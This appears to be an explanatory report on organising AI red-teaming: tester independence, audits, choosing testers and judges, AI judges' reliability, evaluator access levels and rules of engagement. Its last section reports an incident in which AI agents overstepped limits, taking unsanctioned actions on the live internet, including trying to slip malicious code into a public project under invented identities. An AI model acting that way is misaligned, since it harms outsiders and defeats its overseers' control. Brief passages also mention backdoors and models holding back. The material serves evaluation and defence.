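Kernan answered the criticism at a Pentagon briefing that September, recorded in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had treated an experiment as if it were an exercise. In the raid, for example, the organisers cared less about blue winning than about whether its commander could gather intelligence and make a plan in time. The large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the organisers couldn't wait for simulated poison gas to clear. Kernan said Van Riper didn't know about some of these limits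 because he had kept away from the control group's information.

Kernan also argued that the sinking resulted partly from the simulation software. The live ships had to stay in approved lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved the virtual fleet to match, which put it much closer to the enemy than the navy would normally go. The staff had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, which kept attacking civilian traffic. He denied that anyone had decided the results in advance, and he put forward only two of the four main ideas as ready for the next stage, holding back the planning database and one other.

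Joint Forces Command later conceded in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that the referees had constrained red "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the script ensured a blue victory.

Both sides were partly right. Kernan's account of the software makes the sinking weak evidence of how a real fleet would fare, and he had good reason to refloat the ships, since ending the war game on its first day would have wasted the remaining time. In the ECB's terms, he gave the defenders a leg-up. But the scripted surrender went further and gave them the objective itself, so a blue victory was no longer evidence that the new ideas worked. Kernan could have closed the assessment when the fleet sank, recorded the result and its flaws, and run the landing as a separate demonstration. But he was both the sponsor and, when it mattered, the referee, so nobody in the exercise could insist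 that he do so.

Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders and, according to Zenko, never received any feedback. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that the Pentagon released part of it only in 2024, after reviewing a researcher's request for eleven years.

### How independent can testers be?

Testers who work for the developer have real advantages. They know how the system works and where it failed last time. They can start before the model is finished and retest a repair the same day. They can also use a version of the model without safeguards, without first spending weeks negotiating confidentiality. In the ECB's experience, the more relevant information a bank gives its outside testers, the more it gains from the test, which suggests how much such knowledge matters.

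But the ECB also warns that internal testers may be so used to the organisation's systems and habits that they no longer notice what is odd about them. They also know which attacks the alarms can detect, an advantage a real outsider wouldn't have. The ECB therefore allows internal testers only in exceptional cases, and never for significant banks. A bank that has used them for two tests in a row must bring in outsiders for the next, and the ECB recommends including an experienced outsider in any internal team.

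These rules suit a bank that runs a full test every few years, but they would be a poor model for an AI developer's everyday work, since no outside firm could keep up with every new version. It makes sense for internal testers to handle the frequent finding and fixing of problems, and for outsiders to test the claims that the developer wants other people to believe. The internal team should report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date.

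Paid contractors bring a fresh view, but they usually want another contract. They might go easy on a client, or fill a report with trivial failures to justify the fee. Payment alone needn't ruin a test, though. Banks also choose and pay their own testers under TIBER-EU, but the test manager can block an unsuitable choice. When a company hires a red team for its email assistant, there is usually nobody who can do that.

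An evaluator who takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may worry that the developer will provide the next model only days before launch, or not at all.

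Brundage and colleagues propose to replace these arrangements with audits, in which outside experts with deep access check a developer's claims about safety and security. An audit would cover the whole company, including how it makes decisions and protects its models from theft, so a red-teaming exercise would supply only part of the evidence. To protect the auditors' independence, they recommend that:

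- auditors disclose their financial relationships;
- standard terms of engagement stop developers from shopping around for a friendly auditor;
- people wait for a set period before moving between auditing and the AI industry, in either direction;
- auditors choose their own measures and criteria, while developers may correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions;
- a separate body oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

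They also want somebody to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and call this urgent.

Because audits differ in depth, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels so that readers would know how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and look at risks across the company. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, in the near term, for the most advanced developers. They say the third and fourth aren't yet feasible.

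For a red-teaming report, the lower levels involve questions such as who checked that the testers had the same model as the public. If the testers had only the developer's assurance, the report can still be useful, but readers should know that the result depends on that assurance.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and such organisations could gain work if it were adopted. The proposal draws on auditing in other industries, but nobody has yet shown that it would catch more failures in AI. Its levels are still useful because "independently tested" can mean anything from a week of testing through a chat window to months of testing inside the company.

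### Roles for testing a customer service chatbot

Suppose an online shop buys a chatbot that can answer questions about orders and grant refunds of up to €50. The shop wants to know whether customers could talk the chatbot into refunds they aren't owed. It might divide the work like this:

| Role | Who | Decides | Doesn't know during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Head of customer service | Whether the chatbot may grant refunds | The running score |
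| Control team | A risk manager and an IT specialist who didn't work on the chatbot | When to pause, and whether to give a leg-up | Nothing is off limits, but they pass on only what each role needs |
| Testers | Two contractors and an employee from another department | How to ask for refunds | What triggers a fraud alert |
| Defenders | The developer's engineers and the shop's fraud staff | Whether to block a suspicious account | The dates and the test accounts |
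| Judges | Two people from accounts | Whether each refund broke the shop's policy | Who made the request |
| Fix owner | The developer's product manager | How to repair each fault, and by when | The findings, unless real customers are at risk |

A smaller shop could combine some of these jobs. The risk manager could both judge the refunds and referee, because neither job gives them a reason to want a particular result. But the testers shouldn't judge their own attempts, and the head of customer service shouldn't referee, because they may already have promised the chatbot to the board.

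## Choosing testers and judges

The online shop had two contractors and an employee attack its refund chatbot, and two people from accounts judge the results. Other testers would have found different problems. A security specialist might have tried to reach the payment system through the chatbot. A customer with limited English might have discovered that the chatbot misunderstands honest complaints, which nobody trying to get undeserved refunds would notice.

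### Who finds what

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and on observation of three public events, distinguishes expertise in AI, in a subject such as medicine, and in the life of a particular community. Adding ordinary users and automated testers gives an organiser five groups to choose from:

| Testers | Tend to find | Tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security specialists | Routes into connected tools and data, and attacks that take several steps | Bad advice that sounds right |
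| Subject experts | Plausible errors in their own field | Technical weaknesses, and errors in other fields |
| Ordinary users | Failures in everyday requests | Failures that take skill or persistence to produce |
| Affected groups | Stereotypes and gaps in knowledge that outsiders overlook | Harms to groups they don't belong to |
| Automated testers | Many variations on known attacks | Harms that depend on context |

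Subject experts matter most when a wrong answer looks right. The danger with a medical AI system is bad advice, which a tester without medical training may not recognise. Members of a community can likewise spot gaps that others can't. At DEF CON, a community college student asked a model about her small home town in India, which a tester from elsewhere would have had no reason to do, and got only a general answer.

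The interviewees disagreed about how much technical skill testers need. One was annoyed that developers recruit people with no training in testing, and asked why anyone should trust their results. Another, an expert in auditing algorithms, felt that experts like her were less representative of the tools' likely users. The choice of testers should depend on each exercise's threat model, with skilled testers for a skilled attacker and testers who resemble customers for ordinary customers.

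Pay also affects what testers find. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers raised their earnings by filling in a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another and changing the first letter each time. They produced many attacks this way, but the attacks contained very few distinct ideas.

One good tester is seldom enough. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), security professionals found 49 different weaknesses in a computer network, but each person found only 3 to 13. Two of the weaknesses appeared in most people's results, while most of the others appeared in only one or two people's. Even the most productive tester missed about three-quarters of the total. Chatbots differ from networks, but a chatbot that accepts any text probably gives testers at least as much room to miss things.

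In practice, testers and judges are often chosen from a narrow group. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. All had computer science backgrounds, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming, although some said they needed such help. One researcher couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking weed were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Another had built a collection about social stigmas and kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the US. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single prompts, so they would miss failures that appear over a longer conversation. Most of the 22 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence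 about academic research than about company red teams.

Public events bring in more kinds of people, but usually after release, when community exercises are easier to organise. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* objects that participants can then only criticise a finished system, with no say in whether or how the company should build it. Confidentiality agreements can also discourage testers from reporting problems. Some contracted testers chose not to tell a company about a safety issue because they wanted to remain free to write about it publicly. A company that recruits campaigners under a strict agreement may therefore not hear what they know.

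### How OpenAI works with outside testers

OpenAI has used external red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to Ahmad and colleagues, its staff first choose which areas to test, based on early evaluation results, past policy problems and how they expect people to use the product. They then recruit testers for those areas. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and whether the model would seek power. For DALL-E 3, misinformation and bias in images mattered more. Testers can add to or refine these priorities once they start work.

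The briefing describes the model and, where relevant, its safeguards. It explains which risks have priority, how to use the interface and how to record results. Testers looking for new risks get open-ended instructions, while those on a structured exercise may get assigned areas and threat models. An interface that looks like ChatGPT encourages exploration, while a data-labelling form leads testers through specific tasks.

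Testers usually write up each finding in a set format, with the prompt and response, the type of problem, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating. This makes it easier to turn the findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI did so in three steps:

1. Staff took the testers' prompts from some of the problem areas as examples.
2. GPT-4 generated many more prompts from these examples.
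3. DALL-E 3 received its requests through a language model, which was supposed to refuse or rewrite anything against the rules. A classifier built on GPT-4 checked whether it had done so.

OpenAI can repeat a test like this on later versions much more cheaply than it can reconvene the experts. But the generated prompts are likely to resemble the originals, so the test mostly shows whether known problems have come back.

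What human testers find can also show where a new test is needed. After testers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, OpenAI studied whether one model could encrypt a message that another could read.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that external red teaming is expensive and that testers who see a model early may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. They add that as models improve, testers will need more expertise to judge how dangerous an answer is. The paper describes OpenAI's method without measuring it, so it can't show how many of these failures an internal team would have found anyway.

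### STAR: telling testers what to attack

Google DeepMind tried a more controlled approach in January 2024. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had 225 testers hold 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. Software wrote separate instructions for each conversation by filling in up to five parameters:

- the rule the tester should try to make the model break;
- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high);
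- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment;
- a topic, which the tester could choose;
- for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target.

A total of 286 people judged the conversations as annotators or arbitrators. Many people both attacked and judged, though never the same conversation. In all, 313 people took part, spending 1,614 hours attacking and 1,622 hours judging, so a budget that covers only testers may leave out half the work.

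To see where the attacks had gone, the researchers compared the conversations with those from two more open-ended exercises, Anthropic's crowdworker study and the DEF CON event. They added conversations that real users of a chatbot had flagged as unsatisfactory. From each collection they took at most 4,000 conversations at random, and software grouped them all by similarity into 20 clusters, which reviewers then named. Some of the clusters show how different the collections were:

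| Cluster | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 1,013 | 140 | 45 | 65 |
| Racism | 645 | 75 | 80 | 54 |
| Medicine and wellness | 564 | 139 | 147 | 124 |
| Help with malicious acts | 39 | 797 | 35 | 13 |
| Account passwords and security | 10 | 9 | 476 | 83 |
| Advice and recommendations | 52 | 20 | 16 | 954 |
| *All 20 clusters* | *3,976* | *3,767* | *3,883* | *3,165* |

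Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage than structured ones like STAR's. That seems right, but the counts don't show that STAR's coverage was broader either. Its three largest clusters hold 56 per cent of its conversations, compared with 52 per cent for Anthropic and 43 per cent for DEF CON. STAR's advantage is that its testers followed their instructions, so the organisers chose where the attacks would concentrate.

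The comparison is also uncontrolled, because the exercises involved different models, people and purposes. Instructions may have shaped the results as well, since the task in one DEF CON challenge was to obtain a hidden credit card number. The later framing experiment by Feffer and colleagues varied only the instructions, but it had no human testers.

"Advice and recommendations" was the largest cluster among the conversations that users flagged, but all three red teams barely tested it. Users may have flagged many of these answers for being unhelpful rather than harmful, but the gap is still a good reason to include testers who behave like customers.

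Assigning targets at random also let the researchers check combinations of race and gender. They found that the effects of race and gender on the model's failures didn't simply add up. For example, the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men. If testers had chosen their own targets, there might have been too few conversations about each group to reveal this.

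### Does it matter who judges?

In STAR, Weidinger and colleagues normally had annotators from a demographic group judge attacks on that group. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. The researchers also had annotators from outside the group judge some of the attacks, to test whether matching by group made a difference.

According to a table in the paper, members of the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for outsiders. The text gives 30 per cent for outsiders, which looks like a mistake because the table has them at 41 per cent for each of the two rules separately. Most of the difference between members and outsiders came from hate speech, where members marked 50 per cent of cases as violations and outsiders 41 per cent. For stereotypes the figures were 44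 and 41 per cent, a gap that could easily be chance.

The groups also seemed to notice different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders appeared more likely to object when the model did not challenge a user's offensive remark. There is no answer key to show which group was right. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark is about have a more legitimate say in whether it is offensive. Their argument is persuasive for offence, but less so for factual questions, such as whether the model quoted a statistic correctly.

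The researchers also tested whether people are better at attacking a model when the attack targets their own group. Matched testers, who belonged to the targeted group, got the model to break the assigned rule in 26 per cent of conversations, and unmatched testers did so in 29 per cent. For breaking any rule, the figures were 41 and 35 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Matched testers may still write more realistic attacks, which success rates don't measure. But if an organiser can recruit only a few people from a group, the evidence better supports making them judges than testers, and judging also spares them from writing abuse about themselves.

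### When judges disagree

STAR had a procedure for conversations on which the judges were far apart:

1. Two annotators read the conversation and choose one of four ratings. The model definitely broke the rule, probably broke it, probably didn't or definitely didn't. Each annotator explains the choice in a few sentences.
2. If the ratings are the same or next to each other on the scale, nobody else looks at the conversation.
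3. If they are two or more steps apart, an arbitrator reads the conversation and both explanations. The same matching rules apply to arbitrators as to annotators.
4. The arbitrator gives a rating and an explanation. The annotators don't hear the outcome.
5. The researchers keep all three ratings.

Arbitrators usually agreed partly with each side and weighed the arguments, for instance over whether bull riding counts as a dangerous activity. However, two annotators can reach opposite verdicts without triggering arbitration, because "probably broke it" and "probably didn't" are next to each other on the scale. An organiser who needs a yes or no for every conversation should send these cases to the arbitrator too.

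Across all annotators, agreement came to 0.50 on a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and random ratings give about 0. A score of 0.50 means that annotators disagreed half as much as they would have by chance. If there were only two possible verdicts, each given half the time, two annotators choosing at random would disagree 50 per cent of the time, so an alpha of 0.50 would mean that the real annotators disagreed 25 per cent of the time. Researchers who classify texts often want at least 0.67. Weidinger and colleagues call their score reasonable and comparable with those in earlier red-teaming studies, but a single annotator's verdict on a conversation like these is not a safe basis for a decision.

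How to respond depends on why the judges disagree. Sometimes one judge has made an error. If one of the shop's accountants overlooks that a customer already returned the goods, the other can point it out and they will agree.

Judges sometimes disagree because the rule is unclear. STAR's annotators disagreed about whether a fictional story that contains stereotypes "promotes" them. Asking more people to vote wouldn't help, because they would interpret the rule differently too. The organiser has to decide what the rule means and have the affected conversations judged again.

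Disagreement is informative when judges understand the rule in the same way, know the same facts and still differ, especially if the split follows group lines. If one judge in five belongs to the group under attack, a majority vote could hide that group's view, so it would be better to report the group's rate and the other judges' rate separately. To check whether a disagreement comes from an oversight or a real difference of opinion, organisers can show each judge the other's reasons and ask whether they want to change their rating, since people tend to correct an oversight but keep a considered opinion.

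Two judges can agree and still be wrong because they lack the same knowledge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) note in *What Counts as Attack Success?* that an annotator may accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

Later research suggests that few teams choose judges as carefully as STAR did. Only 13 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed used human annotation. Eight of the 22 practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had people check results, and most reported no particular criteria for choosing them.

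### How far AI judges agree with people

Scale is the main reason for using AI judges. One interviewee had run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read.

Wan and colleagues compared eight automated judges from published research. They gave all of them the same 1,040 responses to harmful requests, and the paper's first author labelled each response by hand, finding 48 successful attacks. Four of the judges made very different mistakes:

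| Judge | Successes missed, out of 48 | Failures counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation, a content filter | 35 | 45 |

OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human labels on 92 per cent of 1,040 responses, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the successful attacks. Successes were so rare that a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed 95 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore used Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, allows for agreement by chance. OpenAI Moderation scored 0.21, while the best of the eight, a language model with written criteria for harm, scored 0.81.

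Wan and colleagues attribute the differences to three causes. Some judges applied different criteria. OpenAI Moderation, for example, has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of its 35 misses. Some judges made errors, such as flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. Other differences came from the cutoff for success. With one judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6 per cent if a score of 3 was enough and 1.3 per cent if only a 5 counted. A better judge would help only with the errors, and the organiser would still have to choose the criteria and the cutoff.

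All eight judges agreed on 928 of the responses. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 successes, so a person could have found most of the successes by reading only the disputed responses. An organiser could use disagreement among several cheap judges to decide what people should read, though judges that share a blind spot would all miss the same failure. The study used a single human annotator and two fairly old models, and other annotators might have counted different responses as successes.

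AI judges do better when the question is factual. *ASPI* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that ask users to clarify vague requests, reports a kappa of 0.905 between people and an AI judge on whether an attack had succeeded, but only 0.540 on how useful the agent's work was. People also agreed less with one another about usefulness, so the lower kappa probably reflects both the question and the judge.

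An AI judge that performs well in one test may not perform well in the next. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the accuracy of AI judges changed with the attack method, the model under test and the topic. For example, some attacks make a model produce garbled text unlike any that developers used to check the judge. Judges can also be inconsistent. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a judge's score could vary for the same prompt.

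### Checking a judge on a human-scored sample

*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends checking AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests using several judges and measuring how far they agree. The guidance covers automated tests of what models can do and explicitly excludes red teaming, but this advice applies equally well there.

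*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) provides a good small example of how to check an AI judge. The judge had to decide whether a reported software flaw matched a known one. Two PhD students in security labelled 50 randomly chosen reports without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48, and the other two were real matches that the judge had missed. The researchers then looked for false alarms by checking every match the judge had accepted in the whole study, and found one.

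The shop could do something similar if its testers produced 2,000 conversations. Two people from accounts would label a sample without seeing the AI judge's verdicts and resolve any disagreements between their labels. They would then count the judge's misses and false alarms separately, because correcting for the judge's errors requires both counts.

A purely random sample may contain too few undeserved refunds to measure how often the judge misses them. If 5 per cent of conversations contain one, a sample of 100 will include about five, and each one the judge misses will add about 20 percentage points to its estimated miss rate. The shop should add extra conversations that the judge flagged or found doubtful, and correct for this uneven selection when it calculates the rates. The sample should also include every version of the chatbot and every type of attack.

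If the shop rewrites the judge's instructions after seeing the mistakes, it needs a fresh sample of conversations for the final check. Otherwise it will be testing the judge on the same conversations it used to revise the instructions.

### AI as the tester

AI testers can run overnight and try thousands of variations, but like human testers, they differ from one another. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran several AI models repeatedly against the same deliberately weak system. Gemini Flash-Lite broke in completely in 85 per cent of its runs. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 56 per cent, but it took a different route in 98 of 100 runs. Gemini Flash-Lite would be the better choice for checking whether a repair worked because it is more consistent, while GPT-4o-mini's variety would make it better for exploring new attacks.

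AI testers also report failures that aren't real. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), one automated tester reported 26 findings against an AI agent, but only five were real attacks, all of the same type. Three simpler testers running together reported seven findings, and three were real, covering two types. These numbers are too small to show which set-up is better, but they show why findings have to be verified before anyone counts them.

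Another weakness of AI agents is that they stop early. In the comparison with security professionals, the professionals kept submitting findings throughout their allotted time, while most of the agents declared their work finished before time was up, one in under 20 minutes. Those agents were from 2025, and newer ones may persist for much longer. An organiser can easily check this by logging when and why each agent stops.

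*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes six measures for assessing an automated tester: the number of confirmed failures per hour, the range of threats covered, the severity of the failures, the share of false alarms in a sample that experts check, how often the failures can be repeated, and how much the failures differ from known attacks. A tester whose only strength is a high success rate could do badly on most of these.

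### Tired and distressed testers

Red teaming can be unpleasant work. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) point out that red teamers help to create disturbing material rather than only viewing it, as content moderators do, and often play someone they would despise. Some have reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent such distress. When researchers restaged Milgram's obedience experiment in virtual reality, participants who gave electric shocks to a virtual learner showed signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. Participants who communicated with her only by text reacted less strongly, but still reacted.

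Not all testers suffer from the work. Anthropic measured its testers' wellbeing and found that they felt positive about the task. Pendse and colleagues rely partly on parallels with other jobs, including acting and conflict photography, so they can't say how common serious harm is. But they make a strong case that employers are responsible for preventing it.

The harm can also make the results less reliable. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, found that testers could feel worse about themselves as they got better at red teaming, which gives them a reason to stop just short of the worst failures. Exposure also made people more sensitive and watchful in daily life, so a judge might rate the same response differently in the fourth week than in the first. Tired testers may reuse a trick that has already worked. Nobody seems to have measured how much any of this shifts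 a success rate, but organisers could measure the effect on judges by having each one re-rate a few earlier conversations.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists several ways to protect testers. Organisers can warn them about sensitive content, let them opt out, encourage breaks, monitor their mood and allow them to choose topics they can tolerate. Ahmad and colleagues add fair pay, informed consent and mental health support.

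Some protections for testers change what the exercise covers. One tester interviewed for *AURA* liked working from a prepared list of prompts, because it was reassuring not to have invented them, but a prepared list won't find many new failures. If testers can choose their topics, the most upsetting ones may get the least attention. The organiser should still let testers choose, but record which topics they declined, offer those to others or to an automated tester, and list any that remain untested.

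## Agreeing access, time and rules of engagement

Before the shop's contractors try to get undeserved refunds from the chatbot, they need to know what they may use and for how long. They might get only the chat window that customers see, or also a copy of the chatbot with its safeguards switched off. The developer might share its own test results or keep them private. These conditions determine how reassuring it is if the contractors find nothing.

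### What each kind of access can show

Evaluators usually sort access by depth. With black-box access, they send requests to the model and read its responses. With grey-box access, they can also see some of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gave each possible next word, or train it further on their own data. With white-box access, they can inspect and alter the model's internal calculations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews what evaluators can learn at each depth and from the developer's unpublished documents.

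| Access | Question it can help answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the finished product | Can these testers get past the safeguards? | Whether a failed attack met a safeguard or a lack of ability |
| A version without safeguards | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | How well the safeguards work |
| The model's written reasoning | Did the model fail at the task, or hold back? | Anything the model did without writing about it |
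| Word probabilities and further training | How likely is a rare answer, and can training bring out a hidden ability? | What inside the model causes the behaviour |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and internal activity | Does the model have abilities or behaviours that no prompt has revealed? | How the whole product behaves, with its filters and tools |
| Documentation | What has the developer tested, and which weaknesses does it know about? | Whether the documents are accurate |

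An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs may need thousands of requests to measure how often it gives an answer that comes up once in a thousand. With access to the model's word probabilities, the evaluator can often make a good estimate from far fewer requests.

More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. Some models have backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Charnock and colleagues expect these to be very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator with the full training data and a complete description of how the model should behave.

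Deeper access probably leads to better results, but much of the evidence comes from models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

### Three access levels for the EU Code

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, time and information, but the Code does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels and matched each to a standard that the Code mentions. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

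| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Model | Outputs, written reasoning, a version without safeguards, filters on or off | Further training, word probabilities, the filters' responses | All internal activity, direct access to the filters |
| Information | The model's standing instructions and tools, sensitive topics in its training data, how well its safeguards perform | Detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | Full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data |
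| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in ability | A release decision that depends on the results |

These levels describe what evaluators receive, whereas the assurance levels Brundage and colleagues proposed describe how much confidence a reader should have in an audit's conclusions.

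The first level includes an unguarded version of the model and its raw reasoning, which many outside testers don't get. The evaluator METR (2026) had both when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

The first level may not usually be enough. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (general-purpose AI) recognise that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. On that reading, many evaluations would need the second level. Charnock and colleagues warn that best practice doesn't guarantee compliance. They also say they worked from public information, so developers may already be giving some evaluators more access than the levels assume.

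### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the developers' side in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It advises giving outside assessors only the information they need and protecting intellectual property such as training data and weights. It also says assessors should show that they can keep secrets before they receive any. The Forum adds that thorough replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

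Charnock and colleagues accept that the security risks are real. An evaluator could work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities, and a leaked list of weak points in its filters would help attackers. Someone who tests models for several companies might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

They think developers can manage most of these risks. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run their analyses through a controlled interface. It can issue accounts that expire automatically, log who opened which file, and show the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Some technical solutions aren't ready for routine use. Secure enclaves, for example, let people analyse data without seeing it, but still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

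The Forum and Charnock and colleagues differ most over access to the unguarded version of a model. For open-ended tests of what a model can do, the Forum says a representative version and its existing documents may be enough, and that a version with limited safety training may "potentially be helpful". Charnock and colleagues include it even in their lowest level of access. They have the better argument, because a refusal is very little evidence of what a model can do. The Forum's caution makes more sense for access to weights, since a developer can't take back a stolen copy.

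The Forum is right that access should depend on the purpose of the test. A tester repeating a developer's experiment needs a nearly identical model and the original prompts and scoring rules. A tester attacking the safeguards needs them in place, a list of known weaknesses so they don't duplicate earlier work, and a clear statement of what content the rules forbid.

### Days, queries and versions

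Evaluators have often had little time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. Later that year, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. In its summary of its 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR describes the versions it could use but not how long it had them.

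In one to three weeks, evaluators can run public benchmarks and try attacks they already know, which is usually enough to find obvious weaknesses. They rarely have time to design a new test, adapt an old one to the model or repeat a run that went wrong. Giving them more documents also won't help much if they don't have time to read them.

A limit on queries can matter as much as a limit on days. Suppose the shop's developer allows 2,000 messages a day for five days, or 10,000 in total. If the contractors test 100 attack goals on both the guarded and unguarded versions, they have 50 messages per goal on each version. That allows 50 attempts if each takes one message, but only five if each takes a ten-message conversation. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts has a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, but only a 5 per cent chance in five.

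Starting early gives evaluators more time, but Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly in the 20 business days before release. If the contractors test the chatbot in May and the developer connects it to customers' order histories in June, the May results can't show whether the new connection leaks data. Retraining in June might also fix some of the weaknesses the contractors found, or bring back old ones.

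Evaluators who start late have the right version but too little time to study it. A sensible compromise is to explore an early version, then repeat the successful attacks and a sample of the failed ones on the final version. The developer should keep the tested version available after releasing a newer one, so that others can check the results.

### What the rules of engagement contain

Rules of engagement are the agreed limits on a test. For the refund chatbot, they might look like this:

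| Rule | What the shop might agree | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Testers may use a copy of the chatbot and ten invented customer accounts, but not the payment system | Other systems, and a clear meaning for the result |
| Forbidden actions | No messages to real customers and no changes to real orders | People who never agreed to take part |
| Data handling | Transcripts stay on one server for 90 days, and testers report any real customer data at once | Customers' privacy, and weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet |
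| Stopping conditions | Testing stops if a real refund goes out, and anyone on the control team can call a halt | Everyone, if something unexpected happens |
| Legal protection | The shop, the developer and the hosting company give named testers written permission for set dates | Testers, from accusations of breaking in |

Written permission matters because the same message can be a test or a crime, depending on who agreed to it. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the US Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to get into computers without authorisation. Permission also covers only the systems of those who gave it, so the shop can't authorise an attack on its customers' email accounts.

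The agreement should also say who may publish what. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on non-public information.

Each limit also narrows the conclusions. If the payment system is off limits, the shop can't say afterwards that the payment system is safe.

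### Limits for the model under test

Rules of engagement traditionally bind the testers, but an AI agent with internet access can also do damage. In July 2026, AISI set agents a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

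In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

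AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they hadn't escaped from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

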